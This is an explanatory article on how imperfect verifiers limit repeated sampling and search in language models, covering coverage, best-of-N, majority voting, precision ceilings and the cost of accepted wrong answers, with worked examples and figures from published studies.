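# Imperfect verifiers as a limit on repeated sampling and search

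## Drawing many candidates and letting a verifier choose

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random from among the likely ones, so the same question can produce different answers. Repeated sampling uses this randomness by drawing many answers to one question and returning the one that looks best. The model doesn't change, and all the extra computation happens when it is used, so researchers classify the technique as "test-time compute" or "inference scaling". The other common technique in this category is longer reasoning before a single answer.

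The verifier that decides which answer looks best makes mistakes. Software tests can miss a bug, and a second model grading the answers can accept a wrong answer that is fluently written. Whether drawing more answers makes up for such mistakes matters to anyone paying for the samples, and to researchers who hope that a weak judge could supervise a more capable model.

### One programming task

HumanEval, a standard benchmark for code-writing models, consists of 164 hand-written Python problems. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes each problem as giving the model a function's name, its inputs and a short description of what it should do, while withholding a set of tests. A problem of this kind might be to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. The right result is 5 for both 3, 9, 5 and 9, 9, 5.

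The model that writes the programs is the generator, and each complete program is a candidate. The tests are the verifier, a term for anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate. A program that sorts the list and returns the next-to-last entry handles 3, 9, 5 correctly but wrongly returns 9 for 9, 9, 5. It passes if no test contains a repeated maximum.

Suppose the generator writes 100 candidate programs and 20 are correct, so its single-sample accuracy, p, is 0.2. The tests accept 18 of the 20 correct programs (the other two exceed a time limit), so the true positive rate, t, is 0.9. They also accept 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so the false positive rate, f, is 0.1. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, here 18 out of 26, or 69%. Although the tests accept only one in ten wrong programs, almost a third of the programs that pass are wrong, because wrong candidates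 outnumber correct ones four to one.

These numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in practice. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) presented HumanEval+, a version of the HumanEval benchmark with many more tests per problem. The added tests exposed a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original ones.

### Four ways to choose

In best-of-N, the system draws N candidates, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The verifier is often a reward model, trained to score answers as people or a reference standard would. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* that a good verifier can pick out a correct answer that turned up only once, but that a larger N also brings in more wrong answers that happen to score well.

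Rejection sampling needs only a yes or a no. The system draws a candidate, checks it, discards it if the verifier rejects it, and repeats until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call this resampling and trace its appeal to the fact that the loop can in principle run indefinitely. (Usage varies: Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, use "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-N.)

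Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no separate verifier. It returns the most common final answer among the candidates, on the theory that correct reasoning leads to the same answer while errors lead to different ones. This works well for math problems with numerical answers but poorly for the list-sorting task, where a hundred correct programs may all be written differently.

Step-by-step search uses the verifier before any candidate is complete. A scoring model rates partial solutions, and the system uses its next samples to extend the promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs also use, rates a partial solution by playing it out further. REBASE, which Wu and colleagues propose, skips this and divides the next round of samples among partial solutions according to their scores.

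The selection rule affects accuracy even when the candidates stay the same. Montgomery and colleagues drew 32 candidates per problem from one open model on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. A single candidate was right 51.9% of the time. Best-of-N with a small trained scorer reached 60.8%, majority voting reached 66.6%, and a vote weighted by each candidate's score reached 68.8%. On GPQA, a set of science questions, best-of-N and majority voting scored nearly the same, at 63.9% and 63.5%.

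### Two factors

Whatever the rule, a wrong final answer has one of two causes. Either no candidate was correct, or a correct one was there and the system returned another. *TRACE* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, writes this as a product, and Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, starts from the same one:

success = (probability that a correct candidate exists) × (probability that the system selects a correct one, if one exists)

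The first factor is coverage, also called pass@N. For a single task it follows from elementary probability. One candidate fails with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.2, as in the list task, ten candidates give a coverage of 89% and twenty give 99%. Even a generator that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred tries. To measure coverage, researchers usually draw a larger batch of n candidates, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of N from that batch that contain at least one correct candidate. This wastes less data than drawing N candidates once and checking whether any is correct.

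The formula makes sampling look very powerful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, warns that reading it as a success rate depends almost entirely on assuming that the draws are independent and that the system recognizes a correct candidate whenever it has one. The second assumption sets the second factor to one.

### Large Language Monkeys

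The study that put the question in its present form took its title from the infinite monkey theorem, by which a monkey at a typewriter eventually produces any given text. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how far coverage climbs when the number of samples runs into the thousands. They used five sets of tasks:

- GSM8K, grade-school word problems in mathematics (128 problems)
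- MATH, harder word problems (128 problems)
- MiniF2F-MATH, problems stated in the formal language Lean, where a proof checker accepts only valid proofs (130 problems)
- CodeContests, competitive programming (140 problems)
- SWE-bench Lite, real issues from public software projects, which the model must fix by editing the code

On the first four, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model produced 10,000 candidates per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each issue, using a software framework that let it navigate and edit the code.

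Coverage rose smoothly on all five. On SWE-bench Lite, the share of issues solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Some of the steepest increases came from weak models. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But no Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, and when p is zero, the formula gives zero for every N.

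The 56% figure is coverage as measured by the projects' own test suites, which determined which attempts counted as solutions. A programmer with a new bug would get the same rate only if such tests already existed and rejected every wrong fix. Brown and colleagues also reported that, for 11.3% of the issues, the test suite gave different results on the same code from one run to the next, though the trend held when they excluded those issues.

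### Why the average climbs slowly

Brown and colleagues also found that, averaged over a benchmark, the negative logarithm of coverage often shrinks roughly as a power of the number of samples, a·N^(−b) for some constants a and b. This is odd because the formula for a single task predicts much faster, exponential decay, since each further draw multiplies the chance of total failure by 1 − p.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) resolved the puzzle in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. Using the Pythia results on 128 MATH problems, they confirmed that each problem, taken alone, does follow the exponential. The average failure rate falls more slowly because the problems differ in difficulty. Easy problems are solved within a few draws and moderately hard ones later, so after thousands of draws almost all the remaining failures are on problems with a very small p. If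 there are enough problems at every scale of difficulty, their exponentials add up to a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law has exponent b exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). This also explains an exception in a separate experiment, which used prompts meant to elicit harmful output. One model produced such output on every prompt within the sampling budget. It had no prompts with a very small p, so its curve fell faster than any power law.

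Under a power law, halving the failure rate requires multiplying the number of samples by 2^(1/b), which is four if b is one half, and each further halving requires the same factor again. In Iyengar's example from the MATH data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The measured coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

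### Where selection stops

Coverage keeps rising slowly as more samples are drawn, but Brown and colleagues did not find the same rise in the ability to select correct answers. For GSM8K and MATH, which have no automatic checker that a user could run, they tried majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model, and voting weighted by the reward model's scores. According to the paper's abstract, all three methods plateau beyond several hundred samples, though the detailed results show them flattening nearer to one hundred. On MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

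Brown and colleagues checked by hand 105 worked solutions that had reached the right answer on GSM8K, and judged over 90% of them logically sound. Most of the reasoning was sound even on problems the model seldom solved, which suggests that the rare correct answers were mostly not lucky guesses. At least on GSM8K, where the problems are easier, a better verifier could have used the reasoning to identify correct solutions.

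Majority voting plateaus because, as N grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the generator produces most often. If a model answers 12 in 40% of its tries and the correct 17 in 30%, a vote over a few tries will sometimes pick 17 by chance, but a vote over a thousand almost never will. Wu and colleagues proved that voting accuracy converges exponentially fast to a limit that depends only on the generator's distribution of answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, identify this limit as the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct, which can be well above the share on which the model is usually right. In their analysis of 500 MATH problems with a small Llama model, the correct answer appeared in most tries on only 20% of the problems but was the most common answer on 45%, because the errors were split among several alternatives. Voting accuracy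 had nearly reached 45% after 64 tries.

The gap also remains with recent models and purpose-built selectors. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had one language model compare candidates in pairs and compute fine-grained scores. They applied this method to Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long command-line tasks, and to SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked benchmark related to SWE-bench Lite.

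| Tasks and generator | Candidates per task | One candidate | After selection | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 27% | about 43% (vote) | 98% | Iyengar |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 77% | 87% (vote) | 100% | Bay and Yearick |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 256 | about 27% | 45% (vote) | 88% | Bay and Yearick |
| Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% (model as verifier) | 92.1% | Kwok and colleagues |
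| SWE-bench Verified, three models | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% (model as verifier) | 84.4% | Kwok and colleagues |

On SWE-bench Verified the selector captured about a quarter of the available improvement, and on Terminal-Bench a little over a third. Selection can also fail to improve accuracy. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models on finding the right point to click in a screenshot. Drawing eight samples raised coverage by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points over the model's single default answer, but choosing the most central of the eight changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points. The correct point was often rare among the eight, and a rule that favors central points passes over rare answers.

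Drawing more samples raises the first factor toward 1 whenever p is above zero, though it takes more compute. With majority voting, the limit on the second factor depends on how often the generator produces each answer. With a separate verifier, it depends on which errors the verifier makes and how often. In the simplest case, where the verifier only accepts or rejects, the limit is set by its precision, the fraction of accepted candidates that are correct.

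## Accept-or-reject verifiers: the ceiling set by precision

Suppose a system draws N candidates for one task, and a verifier accepts or rejects each. The system returns one of the accepted candidates, chosen at random. If the verifier rejects all N, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure. Returning the first accepted candidate gives the same success rate, so the same analysis applies to rejection sampling that stops after at most N tries.

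### The success formula

With single-sample accuracy p and true positive rate t, the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted is

a = tp

Adding the wrong candidates that the verifier accepts, at the false positive rate f, gives the probability that it accepts a candidate of either kind:

s = tp + f(1 − p)

The system returns something unless the verifier rejects all N candidates, which happens with probability (1 − s)^N. Whatever the system returns is an accepted candidate, and a fraction a/s of accepted candidates are correct. Multiplying the two gives

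success after N candidates = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves this as the one-generator case of a formula for several generators that share a budget. As N grows, (1 − s)^N shrinks to zero and success rises to a/s, the verifier's precision on this task. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the same limit from Bayes' rule, because rejection sampling amounts to drawing from the generator conditional on the verifier accepting.

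If a generator is right one time in ten (p = 0.1) and the verifier is fairly good (t = 0.9, f = 0.05), then a is 0.09, s is 0.135, and the ceiling is 0.09/0.135, or 67%.

| Candidates (N) | Coverage | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 16.8% | 8.4% | 74.8% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 34.4% | 17.2% | 48.4% |
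| 10 | 65.1% | 51.0% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 63.0% | 31.5% | 5.5% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 66.6% | 33.3% | 0.1% |

In every row, correct answers outnumber wrong ones by two to one. Further candidates make the system more likely to return something, but they do nothing for the reliability of what it returns. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, make the same observation about training data that a verifier has filtered: for a given task, the chance that an accepted solution is wrong does not explicitly depend on N. (It does rise with the number of attempts across a set of tasks whose difficulty nobody knows in advance.)

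For one fixed task, the success curve flattens but never falls. Each additional candidate multiplies the remaining distance to the ceiling by 1 − s, here 0.865, so 21 candidates are enough to reach 95% of the ceiling. The curve can fall only under other conditions, such as a penalty for wrong answers on tasks of unequal difficulty, or a verifier that ranks candidates by score.

### What the formula assumes

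The formula assumes that candidates are independent given the task and that p, t and f stay constant across draws. Iyengar notes that it does not model dependence among candidates, such as duplicate or near-duplicate answers, and that this could bias predictions, especially at large N.

The formula still holds when the generator repeats the same wrong answer, as long as the draws are independent. Suppose each draw has a 3% chance of producing one particular wrong program that always passes the tests. That program may appear many times in a large batch, but its 3% is already included in f(1 − p). The formula fails when one draw influences another, for example when a system shows the generator its rejected attempts and asks for something different. This feedback can raise p over successive draws, but it can also steer the generator towards errors the verifier misses, which raises f.

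### Acceptance multiplies the odds

The ceiling is easier to reason about as odds, the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being wrong. Among accepted candidates, the odds are tp to f(1 − p), which rearranges to

odds after acceptance = (t/f) × p/(1 − p)

Acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by t/f, regardless of N. In the example, t/f is 18 and the odds before checking are 1 to 9, so the odds after acceptance are 18 to 9, or 2 to 1. Medical statisticians use the same ratio, called the "likelihood ratio", to work out how much a positive test should raise the suspicion of a disease. When a disease is rare, even a good test can produce mostly false positives, and when correct answers are rare, even a good verifier can accept mostly wrong ones.

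If the verifier stays the same but the task is harder, so that only one candidate in a thousand is correct, acceptance raises the odds that a candidate is correct from 1:999 to 18:999, and the ceiling drops to about 1.8%. Coverage passes 99.99% by 10,000 candidates, but that hardly matters, because the system nearly always stops at a wrong answer long before it draws a correct one. By a formula from Dorner and colleagues, the verifier accepts its first candidate after 1/s draws on average, which here is about 20, whereas a correct candidate appears on average only once in a thousand draws.

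To get 90% precision at p = 0.001 with the same t, the verifier would need f near 1 in 10,000, 500 times lower than before. When correct answers are rare, the false positive rate that a given precision allows shrinks in proportion to p. To be 95% confident that f is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would have to run the verifier on about 30,000 candidates known to be wrong and see it accept none.

This makes the steep coverage gains that Brown and colleagues found in weak models much less useful. Pythia-160M solves MATH problems in 0.27% of tries on average. On a problem with that success rate, a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 would cap success below 5%. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of AI systems that generate possible discoveries and retain those that pass a check, similarly concludes that reducing false positives takes more and more verification effort near the frontier of discovery.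 It adds that a retained wrong result can shape what the system generates next, so that the same error keeps coming back.

### When a verifier helps at all

The odds improve whenever the verifier accepts correct candidates at a higher rate than wrong ones (t/f > 1). If t equals f, acceptance is independent of correctness, and as Dorner and colleagues note, the accuracy of rejection sampling is then p. If t is below f, filtering makes the returned answers less accurate than unfiltered ones.

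The condition t > f is easy to meet and guarantees little. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight language models judging solutions to the MATH-500 problems. Averaged over all candidates, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of correct solutions but also 50.7% of wrong ones. At those rates t/f is only 1.8, so on a problem that the generator solves half the time, the ceiling would be 65%.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used the ceiling to measure how much a verifier can help a particular generator. Their "verifier gain" is precision minus single-sample accuracy, or 67% − 10% = 57 percentage points in the running example. They tested it by pairing 12 language models as generators with the same 12 as verifiers. For each problem, they sampled answers until the verifier accepted one, and kept the last answer if it accepted none. The predicted gain correlated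 considerably more strongly with the measured gain when they allowed ten attempts than when they allowed three, as expected, since verifier gain describes the limit of many attempts.

Lu and colleagues also found that a verifier's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, does not reliably predict the gain. In the running example, 90% of the candidates are wrong, so a verifier that rejects everything is right 90% of the time but useless. The verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 is right 94.5% of the time, only 4.5 percentage points more, yet it raises the reliability of the answers from 10% to 67%.

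Training on a noisy verifier's verdicts, like resampling, helps only if t exceeds f, but it doesn't have resampling's ceiling on accuracy. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes reinforcement learning in which a model gets a reward whenever an error-prone verifier accepts its answer. In its mathematical model, the direction of learning depends only on the sign of t − f. Wrong answers die out during training if t is larger and take over if f is larger. Noise that doesn't change the sign mostly affects how long learning takes. When t is larger, training avoids the ceiling because each update raises p, whereas resampling draws from a fixed generator. This result depends on t − f staying positive as the model improves, and there is evidence, discussed below, that f rises when generators get stronger.

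Checking the same candidate again can also improve the odds, without any training. If the second check were fully independent of the first, passing it would multiply the candidate's odds by 18 again, raising precision in the example from 67% to 97%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes repeated independent checks of one candidate, which make the verdict more reliable, from drawing different candidates, which is a form of search and does not change the verifier's reliability. Independent checks are hard to get, though, because a deterministic test suite gives the same verdict every time, and a language model that was fooled by a wrong argument may well be fooled by it again. According to the paper, repeated agreement from a learned judge is not enough to justify treating its verdict as more reliable.

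### Small budgets hide the ceiling

With only a few candidates, a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers can do almost as well as one that never does. If the verifier in the example had the same t but an f of zero, its success rate would be 1 − (1 − tp)^N. With two candidates, it would succeed 17.2% of the time, against 16.8% with f = 0.05. With ten, the figures are 61.1% and 51.0%, and with fifty they are 99.1% and 66.6%.

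Iyengar proves that the difference is at most N times f. The two systems can return different answers only if the imperfect verifier accepts at least one wrong candidate, and the chance of that in N draws is at most N·f(1 − p). If f is 1 in 1,000, the difference with ten candidates is at most one percentage point.

The actual loss is often much smaller than the bound. In the example with two candidates, the bound is 9 points and the actual loss is 0.4 points. Accepting a wrong candidate lowers the success rate only if the same batch also contains a correct candidate that the verifier accepts. Otherwise the system would have failed anyway, by returning nothing.

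A developer who tests a verifier on two or three candidates per task and looks only at the success rate will therefore learn very little about the ceiling. The rate of wrong answers is more informative. At N = 2, the system already returns a wrong answer 8.4% of the time with the imperfect verifier and never with the other. Whether that matters depends on the use, since a user may much prefer no answer to a wrong one.

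### Rejected correct answers mostly cost compute

A verifier can also reject correct candidates. If f is zero, these false rejections make the search longer but have no effect on the ceiling, which is 100% for any t above zero. The average number of draws needed to get an acceptance is then 1/(tp). For p = 0.1, that is about 11 draws at t = 0.9 and 100 draws at t = 0.1. Stroebl and colleagues treat false rejections as the lesser problem because the system can keep sampling until the verifier accepts a correct candidate.

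When f is above zero the argument is weaker, because every correct candidate the verifier rejects gives it another chance to accept a wrong one. The ceiling depends on t and f only through the ratio t/f, so halving t lowers it exactly as much as doubling f. But t is usually large and f small, so a change of the same number of percentage points matters more for f. In the example, lowering t by ten points, from 0.9 to 0.8, brings the ceiling down from 67% to 64%, while raising f by ten points, from 0.05 to 0.15, brings it down to 40%. From the original 67%, accepting every correct candidate would raise the ceiling only to 69%, while rejecting every wrong one would raise it to 100%.

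Making a verifier stricter can therefore improve results if enough extra candidates can be drawn. Suppose stricter instructions lower t from 0.9 to 0.6 and f from 0.05 to 0.01. The ceiling rises from 67% to 87%, but the average number of draws needed for an acceptance rises from about 7 to about 14. With ten candidates, the stricter verifier lowers the success rate from 51% to 44%, but with twenty it raises the rate from 63% to 66%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) recommends tuning the prompts of individual verifiers for precision because, when there are many candidates, missing some correct ones is acceptable if the verifier's acceptances are highly reliable.

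With only one candidate, rejecting a correct solution leaves the problem unsolved. Iyengar found this on SWE-bench Verified, using a language model to judge an agent's proposed code changes. Submitting the agent's only attempt without checking it resolved 32.5% of the issues, while submitting it only if the judge gave it at least a 50% probability of being correct resolved 25.1%.

More sampling cannot help if the verifier rejects every correct answer to a task. In that case t is zero, so the success rate is zero for every N, and if f is above zero, any answer the system eventually returns is wrong. Stroebl and colleagues say it is unclear whether this happens in practice, but their appendix describes a similar case. On 28 tasks from MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, the extended test suite rejected every program that had passed the basic tests, from every model they tried. The main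 cause was a fault in how the suite compared large numbers, and they dropped the tasks from the analysis. A system that used this suite as its verifier would have gained nothing from extra samples on those tasks.

### The error rates belong to a pair

Both t and f depend on the generator as well as the verifier. For example, f is an average over the wrong answers that a particular generator produces, and some wrong answers are easier to spot than others.

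In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers, including answers to 2,347 mathematics problems. As verifier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Even if the verifier had accepted every correct solution from both generators, t/f would have fallen from 3.1 to 1.2, a level at which verification barely helps. Zhou and colleagues compared the generators on problems where each had produced at least one wrong answer, so a difference in problems alone does not explain the drop. They attribute it to strong generators carrying an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument, whereas weak generators contradict themselves.

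Lu and colleagues found that verifiers are more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own, and that models gain least from checking their own work. Precision measured with one generator may therefore not hold for its successor.

### When a weak model can never catch up

Repeated sampling is attractive partly because many attempts by a cheap, weak model might replace one attempt by an expensive, strong one. According to Stroebl and colleagues, this is impossible at any sampling budget if the strong model's single-sample accuracy exceeds the weak model's ceiling. That ceiling is the probability that the weak model's answer is correct given that the verifier accepted it.

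Write p_w for the weak model's single-sample accuracy and p_s for the strong model's. The weak model's success rate stays below its precision for every N, so it can never catch up if

p_s > t·p_w / (t·p_w + f(1 − p_w))

or, in odds,

p_s/(1 − p_s) > (t/f) × p_w/(1 − p_w)

The weak model cannot match the strong model if the strong model's odds of being right are more than t/f times its own, with both rates measured on the weak model's answers. The weak model in the running example has a ceiling of 67%. It can match a strong model that is right 60% of the time by drawing 16 candidates, but it cannot match one that is right 70% of the time with any number of candidates. To match a model that is right 90% of the time, it would need a verifier with f just below 0.011, less than a quarter of its current value. Stroebl and colleagues tested the inequality on programming benchmarks and found weak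 models whose ceilings were below the strong model's accuracy.

The comparison favors the weak model because only it gets a verifier. If both models used one with t/f = 18, a strong model that is right half the time would have a ceiling of 95%, well above 67%. With equal error rates, filtering multiplies both models' odds of being right by the same factor, so the ratio of those odds stays the same.

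Error rates are unlikely to be equal, however, because f rises with the strength of the generator. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate to low difficulty, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter 64 answers per problem from each of Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B. They then measured the share of correct answers among those GPT-4o accepted, which estimates each model's ceiling. Filtering reduced the larger model's lead from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, largely because the smaller model's mistakes were easier to detect.

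## Tasks of unequal difficulty and the cost of accepted errors

Averaging over a benchmark's tasks cannot by itself make accuracy fall as the system draws more candidates, because the success rate does not fall on any single task.

Easy tasks usually get an accepted answer within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, more attempts can lower the average value of sampling.

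### Half the tasks easy, half impossible

In this example, a generator has a 50% chance per attempt of solving each task in one half of a set (p = 0.5) and no chance of solving the others (p = 0). On every task, the verifier accepts all correct candidates and 2% of wrong ones (t = 1, f = 0.02). The system returns the first accepted candidate, or nothing if the verifier accepts none in K attempts. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and an unanswered task scores 0.

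On an easy task, each attempt has a 0.5 chance of yielding an accepted correct candidate and a 0.01 chance of yielding an accepted wrong one, so precision is 0.5/0.51, or 98%. On an impossible task it is zero. The average reward is

½ × [(0.5 − 4 × 0.01)/0.51 × (1 − 0.49^K) − 4 × (1 − 0.98^K)]

The gain on easy tasks (the first term) is nearly complete after five attempts, but the loss on impossible tasks (the second term) keeps growing for more than a hundred.

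| Attempts allowed (K) | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | False-positive share | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 1.5% | 73.5% | 5.7% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 43.3% | 3.8% | 52.9% | 8.1% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 47.6% | 5.8% | 46.6% | 10.8% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 49.0% | 10.1% | 40.9% | 17.1% | 0.08 |
| 13 | 49.0% | 12.5% | 38.5% | 20.4% | −0.01 |
| 50 | 49.0% | 32.8% | 18.2% | 40.1% | −0.82 |

The reward peaks at three attempts and is negative by thirteen, although neither the generator nor the verifier gets worse along the way.

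Precision on any one task stays the same across attempts, but repeated rejections are evidence that the task is impossible. The verifier rejects 49% of candidates on easy tasks and 98% on impossible ones, so each rejection halves the odds that the task is easy. After three rejections, those odds are 1 to 8. An answer accepted on the first attempt has a 94% chance of being correct, compared with 75% on the fourth attempt and 5% on the tenth.

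### When another attempt is worth making

Let c be the cost of a wrong answer when a correct one earns 1. An accepted answer that is correct with probability q is worth q − c(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if

q > c/(1 + c)

With c = 4, the threshold is 80%. In the example, an answer accepted on the third attempt has an 85% chance of being correct and one accepted on the fourth has a 75% chance, so the system should stop after three attempts.

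On a single task, q is constant, so further attempts either always add value or always subtract it. The average across tasks can rise and then fall because further attempts add value on some tasks and subtract it on others, and the gains level off before the losses do. If precision were above c/(1 + c) on every task, the average would never fall, however much the tasks differed in difficulty.

In this example, doubling c, the cost of an accepted error, lowers the best number of attempts, K, by one. The best K is 5 when c is 1, 4 when c is 2, 3 when c is 4 and 2 when c is 8. Once c exceeds about 17, even the first attempt loses value on average, so the best K is zero. If c is zero, there is no best K, because every further attempt helps or does no harm.

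### Accuracy, the false-positive share and net value

In the table, accuracy flattens at 49%, the false-positive share rises, and net value falls after the third attempt. Only the fall in net value depends on the assumed cost of accepted errors.

The false-positive share rises with the number of attempts needed only if tasks differ in difficulty, whereas accuracy would flatten at the verifier's ceiling even if all tasks were equally hard. Rao and colleagues prove that the share rises, assuming the same f on every task, and they also measured the rise in mathematics. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote up to eight solutions per problem, and the verifier compared each final answer with a reference answer. Three mathematics PhDs then judged 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group a solution came from. They judged 28% wrong on problems where one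 of the first two attempts had passed and the other had failed, 35% where the first acceptance came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% where it came on the fifth to eighth.

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is unlikely to be. Two language models that judged 1,000 solutions per group found fewer errors, but both found that the share of solutions with errors roughly doubled from the first group to the last. Many of the errors were presumably faulty reasoning that led to the right answer, because the verifier checked only the answer.

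The false-positive share does not always rise with more attempts if f varies from task to task. Suppose the verifier never errs on the easy tasks but accepts 90% of the wrong candidates on the impossible ones. It then accepts wrong answers early, and the false-positive share falls from 64% after one attempt towards 50% as attempts increase.

Majority voting can become less accurate as calls are added, whether or not wrong answers carry a penalty. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5's voting accuracy on high-school physics questions rose and then fell as they added calls. Extra votes make the right answer more likely to win on easy questions but less likely on hard ones. For two-choice questions, they derive the best number of calls. If the model is right 75% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half, voting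 accuracy rises from 60% with one call to 67% with eleven, then falls towards 50% as more are added. An accept-or-reject verifier cannot produce this decline, because a later candidate never replaces an answer the system has already accepted.

### The cost experiment on HumanEval

Stroebl and colleagues measured net value with real programs. For each model, they generated 200 programs per HumanEval task, using the benchmark's own tests as the verifier and the larger HumanEval+ suite to decide which passing programs were correct. They took the programs in random order and stopped at the first one that passed. That program earned 1 point if it was correct and lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points if it was wrong, depending on the penalty being tested. A task with no passing program among the first K scored 0. They averaged the reward over 1,000 random orderings of the same programs at every K up to 200.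 The scoring ignored computation, and subtracting points for it would have lowered the best K further.

At a cost-benefit ratio of 4, the best K was five or less for the four models plotted, all from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the ratio was high enough, the best K was zero, because the expected harm from wrong programs outweighed the benefit of correct ones at every K. The curves for GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, were nearly flat, as expected for a model that solves most of the tasks on its first attempt.

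Stroebl and colleagues attribute the decline to most tasks being either easy or hard for a given model. To check this explanation, they built a model much like the worked example, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Single-sample accuracy averaged 87% on the 58% of tasks they classed as easy and 13% on the rest, and the tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, the best K is three when an accepted error has a cost of 0.7, two at a cost of 1, and one at a cost of 2.

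With the same values, the best K depends heavily on the cost of an accepted error. Precision on the hard tasks is 37%, so below a cost of about 0.6 even those tasks are worth further attempts and the curve never turns down. Above a cost of about 5, the best K is zero. Stroebl and colleagues say they have no evidence about which cost-benefit ratio applies in any real deployment. They expect it to be far above 1 where a bug could become a security hole, and low enough elsewhere that more attempts remain practical.

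The Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models were an exception. Their false-positive share rose much more gradually with K than Llama 3.1 70B's, which climbed steeply. The best K for those families was therefore much higher, especially at low cost ratios. Stroebl and colleagues could find no intuitive reason for the difference.

This may be because a weaker generator needs more attempts even on its easier tasks, so later acceptances still include correct answers, though their experiment did not test this. If p on the easy tasks in the worked example is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the false-positive share starts higher but rises only from 28% to 33% over ten attempts, instead of tripling. At a cost of 1, the best K increases from 5 to 14. At a cost of 4, it drops to zero, so a slower rise in the false-positive share does not make the generator safer to use.

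### Returning nothing

Further attempts can reduce net value only if the system is allowed to return nothing. Suppose that in the worked example it must always answer, and returns its last candidate if the verifier has rejected all K. It then loses 4 points on every task without a correct answer. The average reward is −2.75 with one attempt and rises towards −1.55 with more, so further attempts always help, but the system never does as well as one that leaves every task unanswered. With a cap of three attempts, the average reward is 0.28 if the system can abstain and −1.84 if it can't, a difference of about 2.1 points per task.

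A cap on attempts is a crude way to abstain because it applies the same limit to every task. A system that could distinguish easy tasks from impossible ones in advance would skip the impossible ones and sample each easy one until an answer passed, averaging 0.45.

Most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that when a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, "I don't know" is never the best response. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, grade this way. On such a benchmark, accepting a wrong program scores the same as submitting nothing, so the score does not show the harm from extra attempts.

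Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the instructions and telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a corresponding threshold. For a penalty of c, the threshold is again c/(1 + c), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

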